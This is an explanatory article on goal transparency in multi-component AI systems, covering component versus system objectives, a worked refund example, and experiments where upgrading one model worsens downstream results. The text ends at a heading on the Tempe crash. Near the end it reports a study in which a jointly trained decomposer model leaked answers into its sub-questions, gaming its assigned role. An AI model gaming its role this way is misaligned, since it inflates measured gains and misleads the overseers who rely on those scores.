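# Goal transparency in AI systems built from several components

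## What it means for a chain of AI components to have a goal

Goal transparency is the degree to which an outsider can find out what goal an AI system as a whole pursues and check it against the purpose stated by the developer or operator. The term has no founding paper and is not well established in the literature. Goal transparency matters mainly for systems that chain several models together. A self-driving car uses one model to estimate distances and another to detect pedestrians; a voice assistant transcribes speech, analyses the text and ranks possible replies. Engineers often train these models separately and score each on its own narrow task, and these scores need not measure how the finished product affects its users.

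A product built from a chain of AI components behaves as if it were pursuing a goal. "Goal" and "pursue" are shorthand for that regularity in behaviour and don't imply that the machine has wishes. The goal is hard to identify because a chain of ten models has ten scores, perhaps a sentence on a product page, and a log of what it did last month, and these can indicate different goals.

### Systems as graphs of components

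A component is a part of a system, usually a trained model, that takes inputs and passes its output to other parts or outside the system. Its performance function is the score, such as classification error, that its makers use to train it, tune it or decide whether to accept it.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, describe a system of such components as a directed acyclic graph: a set of points joined by arrows, in which no path of arrows leads back to its start. Each point is a model. An arrow from $v$ to $w$ means that $w$ takes the output of $v$ as part of its input, which makes $v$ upstream of $w$ and $w$ downstream of $v$. If $P_w$ is the set of models with arrows into $w$, the output of $w$ on a raw input $x$ is

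$$f_w(x) = w\big(x^{(w)},\ f_v(x)\ \text{for every}\ v \in P_w\big),$$

where $x^{(w)}$ is the part of the raw input that $w$ receives directly. A pedestrian detector, for example, may take in both the camera image and the distances that a depth-estimation model has computed from it. Every model also has a fixed test set and a test loss of its own. The description contains no separate score for the whole; the system gets worse, in this setting, when the loss of some downstream model rises.

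Newer systems, called compound AI systems, do a task with several interacting parts, often a central large language model (LLM) with search engines, code interpreters and other tools attached. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) represents each system as a looser graph, in which arrows switch on or off depending on the query, loops can occur, and a component's adjustable settings include the wording of its prompt. The paper also scores the system differently, applying one performance metric $\mu$ to the final answer. It defines optimisation as the search for the system $\Phi$ with the highest average of $\mu(\Phi(q_i), m_i)$ over a set of queries $q_i$, where $m_i$ holds any reference information the metric needs, such as a correct label. A real system can have a score for each component and another for the whole, and under either description these scores can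 disagree.

End-to-end training, in which engineers train all the components together on one objective, from raw input to final output, would be the obvious way to make their goals agree, but Wu and colleagues list several obstacles. A firm may get some of its models from a cloud provider and be unable to change them. Its teams may have built their models in incompatible software frameworks, or keep the training data in different data centres. A personalisation model may need an update every few hours, which is impractical for a large language model. Hundreds or thousands of other models can depend on one upstream model, and somebody would have to decide how much each one's error should count.

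Some components make it impossible to train the whole chain jointly. End-to-end training normally relies on backpropagation, which works backward from the error at the output to compute which small change to each adjustable number in the network would reduce that error. A decision tree sorts cases by thresholds, so a small change usually has no effect until it crosses a threshold and flips the result, which leaves backpropagation with no slope to follow. Compound systems have the same problem wherever a web search or a code interpreter sits in the middle of the chain.

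Software firms also had an organisational reason to build systems in pieces long before they used machine learning. They manage large systems through separation of concerns, which means splitting the task, fixing the inputs and outputs of each piece, and giving each piece to one team. In *Auto AI and Machine Learning Systems Design*, a talk that draws partly on his time at Amazon, Neil Lawrence says the drawback is that no team is then concerned with the overall operation of the system. He adds that even if every model in the system is fair and explainable, the system as a whole is not guaranteed to be either.

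Modular design can still help outsiders understand a system. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2019) lists whether people can identify a system's goals and subgoals among the traits that bear on safety, and says that separating and encapsulating sub-components can help. An auditor of a chain can at least log what one component sends to the next.

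### Four things called "the goal"

The lowest-level goals in the chain are the performance functions of its components. Each trained component has at least one, and an engineer can usually state it exactly because the training code contains it.

A system-level measure, such as crashes per mile or tasks completed, scores what the whole system does. Engineers have to construct the link between this measure and the components' local scores. *Optimas* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) gives each component a local reward, trained so that the outputs it ranks higher also lead, on average, to better final results once the downstream components have run. The training data come from trying two candidate outputs and running the rest of the system on each. Changing one component can make the local rewards inaccurate, because the same output from its upstream neighbour can then lead to a different final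 result, and the components downstream start to receive inputs unlike those on which their rewards were fitted. The method therefore keeps refitting the rewards, and accepts a change only if it improves the final score on a small validation set. Across five systems it beat strong rival methods by 11.92% on average, which suggests that tuning components separately misses a good deal of possible performance. The user supplies the final score, so the method can align the components with a system-level measure but cannot show whether that measure is the right one.

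The declared purpose is what the developer or operator says the whole system is for, in a contract or on a product page. It is stated in ordinary language, and the firm may never have quantified it.

The inferred goal is the one an observer ascribes to the whole system because it best explains the system's behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, 2024) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people may justifiably ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. An inferred goal is therefore a hypothesis that observers can test against a log of the system's decisions, although *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) denies that such ascriptions are ever objective measurements.

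Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, draw similar distinctions for single models. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, such as a robot that moves a mug in reasonable time without breaking the mug or anything else. The design specification is the formula the designer then writes, which penalises slowness and encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects. The revealed specification is what the robot does. A single model has one design specification, but a chain has several, which different people wrote for different tasks, and the chain's behaviour results from all of them together.

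Once these senses are distinguished, goal transparency can be defined more exactly as the extent to which an outsider, given access to the performance functions, the system-level measures and a record of behaviour, can establish what the system pursues and compare this with its declared purpose. The nearest precedent is "design publicity", which Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020) propose in *Transparency as design publicity*. They want the public to learn which goal an algorithm serves, how its designers translated that goal into something measurable, how well the algorithm does by that measure, and whether the operator applies it consistently. The translation is seldom obvious. An airline that wants to predict which customers it is losing may count as lost anyone who brought in no revenue for a year, or only those who also did not fly, which leaves out people travelling on promotional tickets.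 Both definitions serve the same business goal but lead to different algorithms. Loi and colleagues also hold that the people who design an algorithm and those who deploy it should have the same goal, and that a mismatch is a problem for accountability. A firm that buys in its components can easily fail this condition, since the vendor of a general-purpose model had no particular customer's purpose in mind.

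Explaining a single output is different from explaining a system's goal. Such explanations are commonly counterfactual, such as "the bank would have granted this loan if the applicant's income had been higher." Loi and colleagues object that this assumes the bank should base its decision on income. They also point out that the properties that matter most for justifying a system, such as how its errors fall on different groups, show up only over many decisions.

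### A returns system that pays the angry

The four senses can differ widely, as an invented example shows. An online shop handles returns with three components. A vision model grades the item in the customer's photograph as damaged or undamaged. A language model grades the tone of the customer's message as angry or polite. Both grades go to a policy (a rule for choosing actions), which either refunds or refuses. The engineers found this rule by policy search, which is any method, including reinforcement learning, that looks for a rule that scores well on a performance function. Here that function is expected cost. A refund costs the shop 40. A refusal has an expected cost of 100 times the chance that the customer escalates the complaint, so the policy refunds whenever that chance is above 0.4. The declared purpose, given on the shop's website, is to refund damaged goods and no others.

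| Customer and item | Chance of escalation | Cost of refusal | Cost of refund | Policy's choice | Declared purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry, damaged | 0.7 | 70 | 40 | Refund | Refund |
| Angry, undamaged | 0.5 | 50 | 40 | Refund | Refuse |
| Polite, damaged | 0.3 | 30 | 40 | Refuse | Refund |
| Polite, undamaged | 0.05 | 5 | 40 | Refuse | Refuse |

The policy gives refunds to angry customers and refuses them to polite ones. If the four cases are equally common, it meets the declared purpose half the time, which is no better than chance.

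This will not change even if both models are perfect. The shop could replace the vision model with a random number generator without changing any decision, because damage raises the cost of a refusal from 50 to 70 for an angry customer and from 5 to 30 for a polite one, and neither increase crosses 40. An auditor who saw only the test results would find two models without errors and a policy with the lowest possible average cost, 28.75 per return. Nobody at the shop wrote a rule favouring angry customers, but anyone who read a month's log of decisions would infer one.

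Suppose a polite customer with a broken kettle asks why the shop refused a refund. A truthful counterfactual explanation is that an angrier message would have brought one. But this explains only one decision, and it is equally consistent with a system in which tone affects only borderline cases. To learn that refunds depend on tone alone, regardless of damage, the customer would need to see the pattern across many returns.

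The theory of algorithms has a similar result. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026) treats a pipeline as a graph of components that rely on predictions. It assigns each component a consistency, which is roughly how close the component comes to the best possible result on its own task when the predictions are right. The system can fall short of perfect consistency even when every component has it. A good result from one component helps only if it also limits how far the next component's benchmark shifts.

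### Why trained components resist checking one by one

Ordinary software also consists of chained parts, and engineers can reason from the parts to the whole because each part has a specification, a precise description of its expected inputs, outputs and behaviour. *Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a database query engine. A parser turns the query into a tree, an optimiser turns the tree into an efficient plan, and a third part executes the plan. The optimiser may change how fast the answer arrives but must never change the answer, and a tester can check that the answer stays the same. If the engine returns something wrong, the engineers check each part until they find the one that violates its specification.

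Trained components seldom have a specification that defines correct output. Kaestner's 2021 lecture slides, *From Models to Production Systems*, contrast two functions. The first computes tax deductions. The comment above it cites the relevant part of the tax code and requires that income be positive and that no deduction be negative, so a single wrong figure proves a bug. The second takes an image and returns a caption. Its comment is only four question marks, because nobody can write down which captions are correct. Engineers settle for a high score on examples and tolerate an error rate that would be unacceptable in the tax function.

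*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a paper from Google, argues that firms need machine learning exactly where they cannot effectively express the desired behaviour in program logic without relying on outside data. As a result, trained components become entangled, meaning that changing one changes how well the others work. The paper calls this principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything". For example, if a model combines signals $x_1$ to $x_n$ and the distribution of $x_1$ shifts, the weight of every other signal may change at the next retraining. Even correcting a signal can cause problems, because a model that learned from a badly calibrated signal has probably fitted itself to the miscalibration, and its predictions are then disrupted when the signal is fixed without notice. Often the owners of a model cannot list what a change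 will affect, because other teams have started to use its output without telling them. Retraining everything downstream may not solve the problem either. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu and colleagues) describes "self-defeating improvements", which are upgrades that leave a downstream model worse off even after it is retrained.

The same problem can arise in the returns system. Suppose the language model's vendor releases an update that is more accurate on the vendor's own test but also grades mildly irritated messages as angry. The angry group now includes calmer people, and among those with undamaged goods the chance of escalation falls from 0.5 to, say, 0.35. Once the shop refits its estimates, refusing a refund in that group has an expected cost of 35, so the policy begins to refuse them. The shop's refund rule has changed, although nobody there changed the cost function or the vision model.

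Stoica and colleagues consider LLMs even harder to specify, because people instruct them in natural language, which is easy to write but full of ambiguity. Developers can force an LLM's output into a fixed format, but this constrains syntax far more than meaning. A tone grade that is always one of two permitted words may still be a poor basis for a refund. Stoica and colleagues think better specifications are within reach for many tasks, and where they are right, engineers will find it easier to tell which part failed. The returns system would gain little from this, because its two models already do exactly what their makers asked, and nobody has specified in a checkable form how the three components should behave together.

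### Whether the cost function simply is the goal

A sceptic can reply that the example contains no puzzle, because the system's goal is the written objective of the one component that picks the action, which is to minimise cost. On this view, the other two models supply information, the website makes a promise that nobody built into the system, and paying angry people is only a means of minimising cost. Rudner and Toner reason in much this way when they describe an objective function as expressing how well a model achieves the objective a human specified, and when they advise policymakers to ask which objective a system has and what perverse behaviour optimising it could cause.

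The objection does well when goals are judged by how well they predict behaviour. Suppose the cost of a refund rises from 40 to 60. An observer who had inferred the goal "refund the angry" would expect no change, while one who had inferred "minimise cost" would correctly expect the shop to begin refusing angry customers with undamaged goods, since refusing them costs only 50. The cost function also gives engineers a simple way to repair the system. At the original prices, if they add a charge of more than 10 for every decision that contradicts the website, the policy refunds damaged goods and refuses all others, with no change to the models upstream.

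Another repair is to remove the language model and leave the cost function unchanged. The policy then receives only the damage grade. Among customers with damaged goods, the average chance of escalation is 0.5, so a refusal costs 50 on average and the policy refunds. Among the rest, the average chance is 0.275, so a refusal costs 27.5 and the policy refuses. The shop now meets its declared purpose in every case, but the average cost per return rises from 28.75 to 33.75. Both versions of the system have exactly the same action-picking objective, so a person who had read only the objective could not tell whether the running system refunds customers for damaged goods or for being angry.

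The sceptic can still hold their position, because both versions minimise cost with the information they have, and that information explains the difference between them. The dispute is about what an outsider wants to know. "It minimises cost" is correct but doesn't tell the outsider who gets the money. To work that out, they need to know what the upstream components pass on and how customers behave.

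The example also favours the objection because it is designed so that exactly one component picks the action and that component's objective can be stated in a sentence. Commercial systems need not meet either condition, so real systems should be tested to see whether an outsider can infer the whole system's goal from the objective of the component that picks the action.

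## Two experiments on whether better components make a better system

Two groups of researchers have tested whether improving one component by its own score also improves the system. They changed single components in real chains of models and measured the effect further down the chain. The answer matters for goal transparency because an auditor who sees only component scores has to assume that better components make a better system.

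### A captioning system with three scores

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studies a system that writes one-sentence captions for photographs. *From Captions to Visual Concepts and Back* (Fang, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how each of the system's three components was built and trained at Microsoft Research.

The visual detector takes a photograph and estimates a probability for each of the 1,000 most common words in a set of human-written captions. Those captions show which words suit a photograph, but not which part of it they refer to. Fang and colleagues therefore divided each photograph into overlapping regions, estimated the probability $p_j$ that a word applies to region $j$, and combined the estimates as

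$$1-\prod_j (1-p_j),$$

which is high if the word fits at least one region. The detector's performance function is cross-entropy, a loss that grows when the detector gives a low probability to a word in the human captions or a high probability to a word absent from them.

The language model receives the detector's words but not the photograph, and produces the 500 most likely sentences. Its performance function is the probability it assigns to human captions, given the words detected in each photograph. A sentence scores well if it resembles an ordinary caption.

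The caption reranker receives the photograph and the 500 sentences and picks one sentence. It scores each sentence by adding up weighted features, such as the sentence's length, likelihood and similarity to the photograph. Fang and colleagues tuned the weights to maximise BLEU, a score based on how many short runs of words a caption shares with captions people wrote for the same photograph.

The reranker picks the system's output, so the sceptic's view implies that the goal of the whole system is a high BLEU score. The system's captions scored 25.7%, higher than the 19.3% for captions written by people. Human judges, however, thought the system's caption was as good as a person's, or better, in only 34% of comparisons. The engineers optimised BLEU in the last step, but someone who took it for the system's purpose would wrongly conclude that the system describes photographs better than people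 do.

A component's score can also improve without improving the final caption. Fang and colleagues tried adding features to the language model that significantly improved its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts the next word. The resulting captions did not score higher on BLEU, and human judges did not prefer them.

### Correcting one component at a time

Building a better detector just to see whether it helps would be expensive, so Nushi and colleagues instead paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to correct the output of one component. They then ran the remaining components as usual on the corrected output and had workers rate the resulting captions. They did this for 1,000 photographs, and the fullest version cost $1,850 in total. A caption counted as satisfactory if most of its raters gave it 4 or 5 out of 5.

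Workers corrected each component differently. For the detector, they looked at the photograph and added objects and activities to the word list or removed them. For the language model, they worked without the photograph, as the model does, and marked sentences that were ungrammatical or described something implausible. The researchers then deleted those sentences. For the reranker, workers looked at the photograph and chose the best of its ten highest-ranked captions.

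| Output that workers corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

Correcting the activities did not help. The share of satisfactory captions fell by seven in 1,000, which could easily be chance. Nushi and colleagues found that the corrections failed to improve the captions partly because the language model sometimes could not make a sensible sentence even with the right verbs, and produced captions such as "A woman holding an office." Correcting the whole word list raised the captions' average accuracy from 3.67 to 4.04 out of 5, but made their English slightly worse, from 4.51 to 4.43.

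The small gain from correcting the language model's output is harder to interpret because workers could delete bad sentences but could not write good ones. The experiment therefore shows the value of filtering but gives little evidence about the value of a better language model. Nushi and colleagues conclude that improvements to the detector need a more capable language model alongside them.

The largest gain came from replacing the reranker with people, although the system's designers had expected the detector to matter most. This fits the sceptic's position fairly well, because the people also had a different objective from the reranker. They chose the caption that best fitted the photograph instead of the one with the best predicted BLEU. But people also understand photographs better than the reranker does, and the experiment cannot separate that advantage from the change of objective.

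Even a perfect reranker would have left many captions unsatisfactory, because for 19.2% of the photographs most workers found no suitable caption among the ten. The vocabulary lacked the word "guitar", for instance, so no reranker could have chosen a caption that mentioned one. In another case the detector correctly listed a horse, but the scene was so unusual that the language model generated no sentence describing it. Both limits come from upstream components and can't be seen in the reranker's objective.

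### Why one component could not always take the blame

One caption in the study described a blender sitting on top of a cake, though the photograph contained no blender. The detector had listed "blender" with a score of only 0.57. The language model had used the word in an implausible sentence, and the reranker had chosen that sentence despite the weak evidence for a blender. Any of the three might have prevented the mistake by performing better, so Nushi and colleagues could not assign it to one of them.

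In another photograph, a teddy bear wore glasses and sat on a keyboard. The detector wrongly listed a computer, and the system produced a caption about a teddy bear sitting on a computer. After workers corrected the list so that every word in it was right, the caption became worse, describing a person in glasses holding the teddy bear. The language model gives a low probability to bears in glasses, so it added a person wearing them to the caption.

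*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) uses these cases to extend the comparison with tax software in Kästner's lecture slides. Correcting the part of a tax program that computes income cannot make the whole program less correct, though it may expose an existing bug in the part that computes deductions. The captioning components have no specifications, so there is no such guarantee when one of them is improved.

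Kästner and colleagues acknowledge that the components of ordinary software do not always work well together either. Telephone engineers developed call forwarding and call waiting separately, and each worked alone, but they conflicted when a call arrived on a busy line. Engineers have dealt with such conflicts for decades by testing whole systems and building in rules to resolve them. Kästner and colleagues suggest that the reranker is a learned rule of this kind. It might, for example, give less weight to sentences containing "person" because the language model so often adds people who are not there.

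If a component has adapted to another component's faults, repairing those faults can do harm until engineers retrain the component that adapted. The same is true of correcting a badly calibrated signal. Nushi and colleagues ran the rest of the chain unchanged after each correction, so their results don't show whether retraining would have removed the harm.

### Improvements that do harm even after retraining

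Wu and colleagues, in *Fixes That Fail*, looked for harm that retraining does not remove. Suppose engineers replace an upstream model $v$ with a new version $v'$, and then retrain a downstream model $w$ on the new inputs to get $w'$. If $\ell_v$ and $\ell_w$ are the test losses of the two models, the upgrade is a self-defeating improvement when

$$\ell_v(v') \le \ell_v(v) \quad\text{but}\quad \ell_w(w') > \ell_w(w)$$

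for at least one model $w$ downstream of $v$. The formula printed in the paper is the implication that such an upgrade violates, namely that if the first loss does not rise, the second does not rise either.

The definition is stricter than the more familiar requirement of backward compatibility, that a new model still get right the cases the old one got right. Suppose an old model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and its replacement classifies 93, but the replacement fails on 4 of the original 90. Accuracy has risen, but a customer's software that relied on correct answers for those 4 images now has a fault. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2020 paper that shares three authors with the captioning study, found that such new errors appear even when the data stay the same, because training involves randomness. Training on large but noisy datasets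 often made compatibility much worse while accuracy rose.

Current models show similar regressions. *FinChart-Bench* (2025), a test of how well models read financial charts, compared Meta's Llama 3.2 with the newer Llama 4. The average score rose from 44.65% to 69.89%, but the score on one type of task fell from 64.00% to 59.70%. A company using the model only for that task would have lost accuracy by upgrading. *Beyond Learning* (2026) describes such regressions as a practical problem with language-model updates and says the usual fixes require more training, task-specific data or changes to the architecture.

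Retraining a downstream model can fix many incompatibilities because the model can adapt to the new pattern of errors. A self-defeating improvement must therefore have some other cause.

### Where the downstream error comes from

To find the cause, Wu and colleagues split the error of the downstream model into parts. Write $R$ for the expected loss on the downstream task. Let $w^*$ be the best possible solution to that task, with no restriction on how it uses the raw input, and let $w^\dagger$ be the best possible model that has to work from the output of $v$. Engineers usually restrict themselves to one family of models, such as linear classifiers, so let $w^\dagger_H$ be the best model in that family. The model they actually train is $w$. Then

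$$R(w\circ v)-R(w^*)=\underbrace{R(w^\dagger\circ v)-R(w^*)}_{\text{upstream error}}+\underbrace{R(w^\dagger_H\circ v)-R(w^\dagger\circ v)}_{\text{approximation error}}+\underbrace{R(w\circ v)-R(w^\dagger_H\circ v)}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

where $w\circ v$ means that $w$ works on the output of $v$.

Suppose the best possible solution has an error rate of 2%. The best model that uses the output of $v$ has an error rate of 5%, the best linear model that uses it has 9%, and the linear model the engineers trained has 10%. The trained model is therefore 8 percentage points worse than the best possible solution. Upstream error accounts for 3 of those points, because the output of $v$ lacks information the task needs. Approximation error accounts for 4, because a linear model cannot use all the information that remains. Estimation error accounts for 1, because training on limited data did not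 find the best linear model. An upgrade to $v$ harms the downstream task only if the total increase in some of these terms is larger than the total decrease in the others.

Approximation error can rise because a more accurate output can also be more complicated. In one illustration from the paper, the upstream model predicts the position of points on a plane, and a linear classifier divides them into two classes. The upgraded model places the points closer to their true positions, but a straight line no longer separates the classes as well. Estimation error can rise because a more complicated boundary takes more data to learn. In a second illustration, the downstream model has only six training examples.

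Upstream error is the most directly relevant to goals because it can rise through what Wu and colleagues call loss mismatch, where the two performance functions weight errors differently. The upstream loss may not penalise an error that ruins the downstream task, or may penalise one that doesn't affect it. Engineers who then reduce the upstream loss may make the upstream model more accurate where the downstream model doesn't need it and less accurate where it does. More data or a more flexible downstream model cannot restore the missing information.

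A related cause is distribution mismatch, in which the upstream loss concentrates on cases that matter little downstream. For example, one model might distinguish cats from dogs, while a second uses the first model's internal features to identify dog breeds. The first model can improve by giving all dogs similar features, but this removes the differences that the second model uses to tell breeds apart.

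Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained image classifiers with many different objectives. Several objectives gave higher accuracy than the standard one on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but when the researchers froze the networks and used their features for other tasks, those features worked substantially worse. These objectives had pulled the ImageNet classes further apart and discarded variation that other tasks could use. The choice of objective made little difference when the researchers retrained the whole network on the new task, but a team that rents its upstream model from a vendor may be unable to do that.

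When a downstream model depends on two upstream models, improving one can also make the system worse by changing how the two models' outputs relate. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and another 80%, but they fail on different cases, so a downstream model can combine them to do better than either. If an upgrade makes the weaker model produce the same answers as the stronger one, its accuracy rises to 90%, but the downstream model no longer gains anything by combining them. Wu and colleagues call the resulting loss upstream compatibility error. They think it could arise between models that predict clicks on an advertisement and models that predict purchases, since a purchase can only follow a click.

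### Better distance estimates and worse car detection

Wu and colleagues then tested a chain like one a self-driving car might use, on KITTI, a public dataset of driving scenes. Two cameras side by side photograph the road. An upstream model estimates each pixel's disparity, which is how far the same point shifts between the left and right images. A fixed formula converts the disparities into a three-dimensional cloud of points, and two other models use the cloud and the images to detect cars and pedestrians.

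Depth is inversely proportional to disparity: $\text{depth}=C/\text{disparity}$, where $C$ depends on the cameras. With $C=400$, for example, an object 10 metres away has a disparity of 40 pixels, and one 40 metres away has a disparity of 10. If the model underestimates both disparities by one pixel, it places the nearer object about 0.3 metres too far away and the farther one about 4.4 metres too far. The same disparity error therefore produces a depth error about 17 times as large for the farther object.

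The baseline model was trained to minimise the error in depth, which gave most weight to distant points. The upgraded model was trained to minimise the error in disparity. The disparity error was 1.28 for the baseline and 1.21 for the upgraded model, but only nearby points improved. Within 20 metres the error fell from 1.32 to 1.21, while beyond 40 metres it rose from 1.12 to 1.20.

They retrained two detectors, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, on the output of each disparity model. They scored each detector by average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the real objects and raises fewer false alarms. A detection counts as correct only if its three-dimensional box overlaps enough with the true one.

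| Detector and task | With baseline disparity model | With upgraded disparity model |
|---|---|---|
| Point-RCNN, cars | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Frustum PointNet, cars | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Point-RCNN, pedestrians | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Frustum PointNet, pedestrians | 43.02 | 43.10 |
| Point-RCNN, pedestrians, trained on nearby ones only | 30.53 | 34.20 |
| Frustum PointNet, pedestrians, trained on nearby ones only | 44.10 | 46.14 |

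Car detection became about one point worse with both designs. The drop is small, but a second measure, which compares boxes from above, fell by about the same amount. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to loss mismatch. Most cars in the dataset are fairly far away, where the upgrade had made the estimates worse. The disparity model's new objective suited car detection less well than the old one, even though disparity error improved.

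The pedestrian results need a different explanation, because the researchers scored pedestrian detection only within 20 metres, where the upgrade had improved the estimates. Point-RCNN still lost almost seven points. Frustum PointNet's score barely changed on the three-dimensional measure but fell from 50.49 to 48.29 on the bird's-eye-view measure. The detectors had trained on pedestrians at all distances, and the upgrade had made the distant ones noisier. Wu and colleagues suggest that these noisy examples made it harder to learn the shape of a pedestrian, which harmed detection at close range too.

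They checked this by removing from the training data any pedestrians more than 20 metres away. The upgrade then helped both detectors, so the upstream output had contained the better information and the detectors had failed to use it. In terms of the decomposition, the harm came from approximation or estimation error.

The repair was less complete than this suggests. Point-RCNN's three-dimensional precision was 34.20 with the upgraded model and the reduced training data, no better than the 34.42 it had reached with the old model and all the data. Frustum PointNet did improve, from 43.02 to 46.14. Because only nearby pedestrians were scored, the results also don't show whether leaving distant ones out of the training data made the detectors worse at finding them, and detecting those also matters when a car is moving fast.

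After the change to the training data, the same upgrade to the disparity model helped pedestrian detection and harmed car detection. Engineers who had tested the model by depth error might have rejected the upgrade as no real improvement. That may be right for cars, but it doesn't account for the gain in pedestrian detection. The people responsible for the model therefore have to decide how much each task counts, and they can't do so from its test score because the answer depends on the purpose of the whole vehicle.

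Point-RCNN's score for cars rose to 68.06 with perfectly accurate disparities, so better disparities do not lower the score for cars in general. The ideal result is the same under both performance functions, but they rank imperfect results differently, and every model that engineers can deploy is imperfect.

The experiment has no component that picks an action, so it cannot test the sceptic's claim directly. It does show that a detector with the same objective, design and training procedure can miss different cars after a change elsewhere in the system. If a driving system used such a detector to decide when to brake, an outsider who read only the braking component's objective would not learn about the change.

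### Remedies and their limits

Wu and colleagues suggest several research directions for reducing such failures. One is to standardise what models pass to each other. For instance, engineers can calibrate a classifier so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. A new version that keeps to this standard should disrupt downstream models less. They also propose training downstream models to tolerate changes in their inputs, training new versions to avoid errors that the old version did not make, and developing diagnostic tools that identify which kind of error has increased.

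These measures address some causes better than others. A standard output format would not have helped the car detector, because both disparity models already produced the same kind of map. The new map was less accurate at long range, and only a different upstream objective could change that. The measures also depend on engineers knowing which models are connected. Wu and colleagues studied interactions between two models at a time, but they point out that three upstream models could have errors that cancel out only when all three are present.

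Training the upstream model on the downstream error would address loss mismatch more directly, where technically possible. Developers would still have to choose between tasks with different needs, and the components can become harder to interpret. In *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, Bakker (2026) jointly trained two language models, one to split questions into parts and the other to answer the parts. The first model began to put answers into its sub-questions, and 86% of the apparent gain from training disappeared when he restricted it to its assigned role.

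Wu and colleagues asked whether fairness behaves like accuracy, so that making an upstream model fairer could make the models that depend on it less fair, but they left the question open. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) gives a partial answer for a different arrangement, in which a downstream developer fine-tunes an upstream model instead of using its output. It shows mathematically that the fine-tuned model does not necessarily inherit an upstream fairness constraint and can even reverse it. The constraint still forces a harsher trade-off between performance and whatever fairness standard the downstream developer wants to meet. A model that its vendor describes as fair may therefore restrict the customer's product without making that product fair.

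### The same problem in retrieval systems

*Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) proposes a way to choose a model for each part of a system. To make the analysis tractable, it assumes that a better model in one part never worsens the performance of the others, which rules out self-defeating improvements. The teddy bear and the car detector are both counterexamples, so the method's guarantees depend on how often such cases occur in a given system.

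In retrieval-augmented generation, a retriever searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question, and a language model reads the passages and writes an answer. Engineers often score the retriever by how many of the relevant passages it finds, or how highly it ranks them. But the language model also reads the irrelevant passages the retriever returns, and these scores may not measure how misleading those passages are.

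Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured this directly. They gave a language model a question and one irrelevant passage, and told it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not contain the answer. The distracting effect of the passage is the probability that the model answers anyway:

$$\mathrm{DE}_q(p)=1-P(\text{NO-RESPONSE}\mid q,p).$$

For a question about Abraham Lincoln's birth date, a passage giving his son Robert's birth date is irrelevant but likely to distract. A passage on an unrelated topic would be easy to reject.

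They then added a reranker, a second model that reorders the retrieved passages to put relevant ones first. The irrelevant passages that remained in the top five were, on average, more distracting than before. Amiraz and colleagues' explanation is that a passage without the answer must closely resemble a relevant one to get past a stronger filter, and this resemblance also misleads the language model. They found similar trends in models of different sizes and from different makers. They also showed that the more distracting a passage is, the more it reduces accuracy, even when the prompt contains a relevant passage too.

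This is not yet a self-defeating improvement as Wu and colleagues define it. The measurement covers only irrelevant passages, and a reranker also brings up relevant ones, which may help more than the distractors hurt. Retraining also helped somewhat. Fine-tuning the language model on highly distracting passages raised its accuracy by up to 7.5% compared with fine-tuning on ordinary retrieval data, so part of the harm occurs because the downstream model has not been trained to handle such passages.

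The size of the effect is also uncertain. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026) gave a small language model, Phi-2, a passage containing the answer, and the model answered 52.5% of questions exactly right. Adding 19 highly ranked passages without the answer reduced this to 24.5%. Replacing 15 of the 19 with real passages from far down the ranking raised it only to 30.5%. Close resemblance to the question therefore accounts for some of the loss, but most of the loss remained, perhaps because of the amount of extra text or the four highly ranked passages still present.

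*Worse than Zero-shot?* (2025) shows a clearer conflict between the two scores. It tests systems on a collection that includes misleading documents. When the retriever returned five documents instead of one, it found more of the relevant ones. But the share of claims for which it also returned at least one misleading document rose from 21.3% to 44.8%, and the answers became less accurate overall. An engineer who judged the retriever by recall, the proportion of relevant documents it finds, would have preferred the setting that gave worse answers. The same change lowered the retriever's precision, so an engineer who also measured precision would have been warned.

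How well retrieval scores predict answer quality seems to depend heavily on which score engineers choose. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026) found almost no correlation ($r=0.05$) between recall, the proportion of relevant documents found, and the scores that human evaluators gave. The study's preferred version of recall did better, but at $r=0.35$ it still accounted for only about an eighth of the variation. *Beyond Relevance* (2026) examined scores that count how many of the facts needed for a good answer appear in the retrieved text. These reliably predicted the quality of the final output, especially where the retriever and the language model had similar objectives, though the link could weaken in more complex pipelines and in those that search repeatedly.

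## Driving systems, from the Tempe crash to single networks

The stereo-vision experiment ended at detection and had no component that steered or braked. A self-driving car does have such a component, and a fatal crash let investigators see how it used the other components' output. On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car from the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a main road, away from any crosswalk. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the crash from the car's own data. The NTSB investigates transport accidents but does not assign legal liability.

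### From sensor readings to a braking command

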